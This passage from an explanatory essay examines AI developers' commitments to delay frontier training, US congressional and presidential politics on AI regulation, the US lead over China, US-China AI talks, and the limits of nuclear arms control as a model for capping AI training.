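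| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is the case Anthropic worries about. The commitment to delay while in the lead may also rarely apply, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The promise to match careful competitors is more useful, because an agreement in the second payoff table depends on developers who will stop if the others do.

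The commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), a model counts as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the company may soon have to decide whether the commitments apply.

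Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it has since delayed its next pretraining run though no rule required it to. But rivals cannot rely on an optional pause, and they may not have been able to rely on the old promise either. An insider who had pushed for the change wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic replied on the online forum LessWrong that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

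Because OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a risky system without them, one careless company could weaken the precautions at a careful one. If each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of cutting corners in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

With ten companies, it is 65 per cent.

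Competition can also improve safety. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says other companies copy Anthropic's responsible practices because they want to attract the same staff. He asks recruits who join because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The strategy probably works well for precautions that take little money or time. Delaying its best model for a year would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits, so rivals have much less reason to copy a delay.

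Staff at the companies seem to see the same problem. In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to help pace the whole field and didn't ask their own employers to stop first. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but they risked little by doing so because it did not commit them to slowing down. A bill that would delay their next training runs along with everyone else's would better test their support.

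### The position in the United States

A federal law would apply to every American company at once, so nobody would have to stop first. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House, according to Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast. They will still need Republican votes to pass a strong law:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
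|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have helped lead calls for action. Overriding a veto would be much harder. After the midterm elections, President Trump told the New York Times that he had "total veto power, so they have to come to us" (Boston 25 News, *Election 2026*, 2026). He also said he would work with Democrats on some issues and veto any "insane" bills (The Korea Times, *Democrats seize US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*, 2026).

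Trump opposes binding limits on AI. In a speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He called AI almost entirely good and said people should manage its few bad elements carefully. He seems to be reasoning from the first payoff table.

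Trump's government has relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. Auditors could give the companies some confidence in one another's precautions, but the accord doesn't stop a company from gaining an advantage by breaking it.

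Wiblin suggests several things Congress could do despite the veto. It could add money for the government's AI testing centre to a budget bill that the president can't easily reject. It could question company staff under oath about which models they are training and with how much compute, which might reveal figures the companies no longer publish. It could also pass measures popular enough to survive a veto, such as a law requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies before they train more powerful models. That law would put a condition on training, but for security rather than alignment.

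The public disagrees with Trump's position more than Congress does. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development, and that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. As he describes them, neither result concerns a ceiling, a licence or the risk of falling behind China, so the large majorities who dislike the present pace might not support a particular limit. Wiblin guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash.

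Wiblin expects that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override his veto. A ban as strict as the one Sanders and Casar proposed would need those votes. In the meantime, Wiblin wants California to act, since a president cannot veto a state law.

### Whether a limit would hand the lead to China

Amodei's strongest reason for rejecting a general halt is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A limit that applied only to American companies would let Chinese ones catch up. How much they would gain depends on the size of the American lead and how fast China could advance without American progress to follow. If the lead is L months, the pause lasts p months, and China advances during it at a fraction s of its usual speed, then

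remaining lead = L − (s × p)

If the United States had a six-month lead over China and paused for 12 months, China would end the pause six months ahead if it kept its usual speed. If China slowed to half that speed, the two countries would be level, and if it slowed to a quarter, the United States would still be three months ahead.

China might well slow down if America paused. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, in which case a pause would leave it with less to steal. Better security would also lengthen the American lead before any pause. A ceiling on training would still let American companies improve their methods, so their progress would not stop completely.

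Nobody has a reliable public figure for L, the United States' lead over China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Comparing training compute overstates the lead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, but better methods have since made each FLOP far more effective, so China's best models are much less than three years behind. The six-month lead in Gan's model of a pause was only an illustration.

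The American government tries to preserve the lead by controlling chip exports. On 16 November, it announced a rule to prevent Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

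Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety, and Wiblin believes stronger controls would help the United States negotiate a treaty. A country with fewer chips has less to gain by continuing alone. But controls also give China a reason to think that the United States wants to win the race rather than stop it. In the second payoff table, that lowers q, the probability China assigns to the United States stopping, and makes China more likely to continue.

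Belfield's proposal would give states some incentive to accept limits, because any country could import advanced chips if an international agency certified its rules for frontier training. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He did not ask for any limit on training in return, so the sale would give China chips for which it might have made concessions.

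### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China said it was willing to work with other countries on a global framework and standards but objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

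The incident channel still needs a lot of work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The channel could prevent either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not reveal a secret training run, because a government could choose not to report it.

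On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Shared tests would be useful for a later agreement that allowed larger training runs only with evidence of safety. Bessent also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

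Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This would restrict how armies use AI, not how developers train it. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. The disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

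In public, China sounds more willing than the United States to accept international rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global regulation. In September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

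These statements don't commit China to anything. Neither Xi nor Guo proposed a limit on training, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour rules that might restrain the leader. But the statements weaken the common American argument that China would never discuss limits. The United States could test that argument by proposing a limit that bound both countries equally. McGuire doubts that current relations would allow much more than the September agreements.

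### How far nuclear arms control is a guide

Supporters of international limits often cite nuclear agreements as proof that rivals can restrain a dangerous technology. Belfield models his certifying agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He models his rules for importing chips on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power in return.

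The nuclear approach of controlling supplies applies well to AI chips. By Belfield's count, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Governments can also offer a bargain similar to the nuclear one, with access to advanced chips in return for accepting limits, since most countries want these chips and few could make their own.

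A nuclear bomb needs about as much uranium or plutonium as it did decades ago, but the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by two-thirds each year. Belfield wrote in 2024 that his plans would be much less persuasive if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, so his comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker now than when he made it. Inspectors also have a harder job with chips than with uranium or plutonium, because chips give off no radiation.

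A small violation may also matter more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have protected either from retaliation. A country that secretly trained a model able to automate AI research might use it to extend its lead before its rival could respond. In the payoff example, cheating would then be worth closer to 10 than to 4, so inspectors would have to catch most violations.

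Private companies own most frontier models and sell access to them, whereas governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit. A U.S. president who signed a treaty on training would have to impose it on some of the country's most valuable companies. Even with the president's support, the treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator voted, which is as many as the Senate needs to override a veto.

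Nuclear agreements also took a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If the incident channel announced in September 2026 took the same nine years to lead to a limit on training, the limit would come in 2035. Wiblin thinks AI companies may be able to fully automate their research as soon as 2027.
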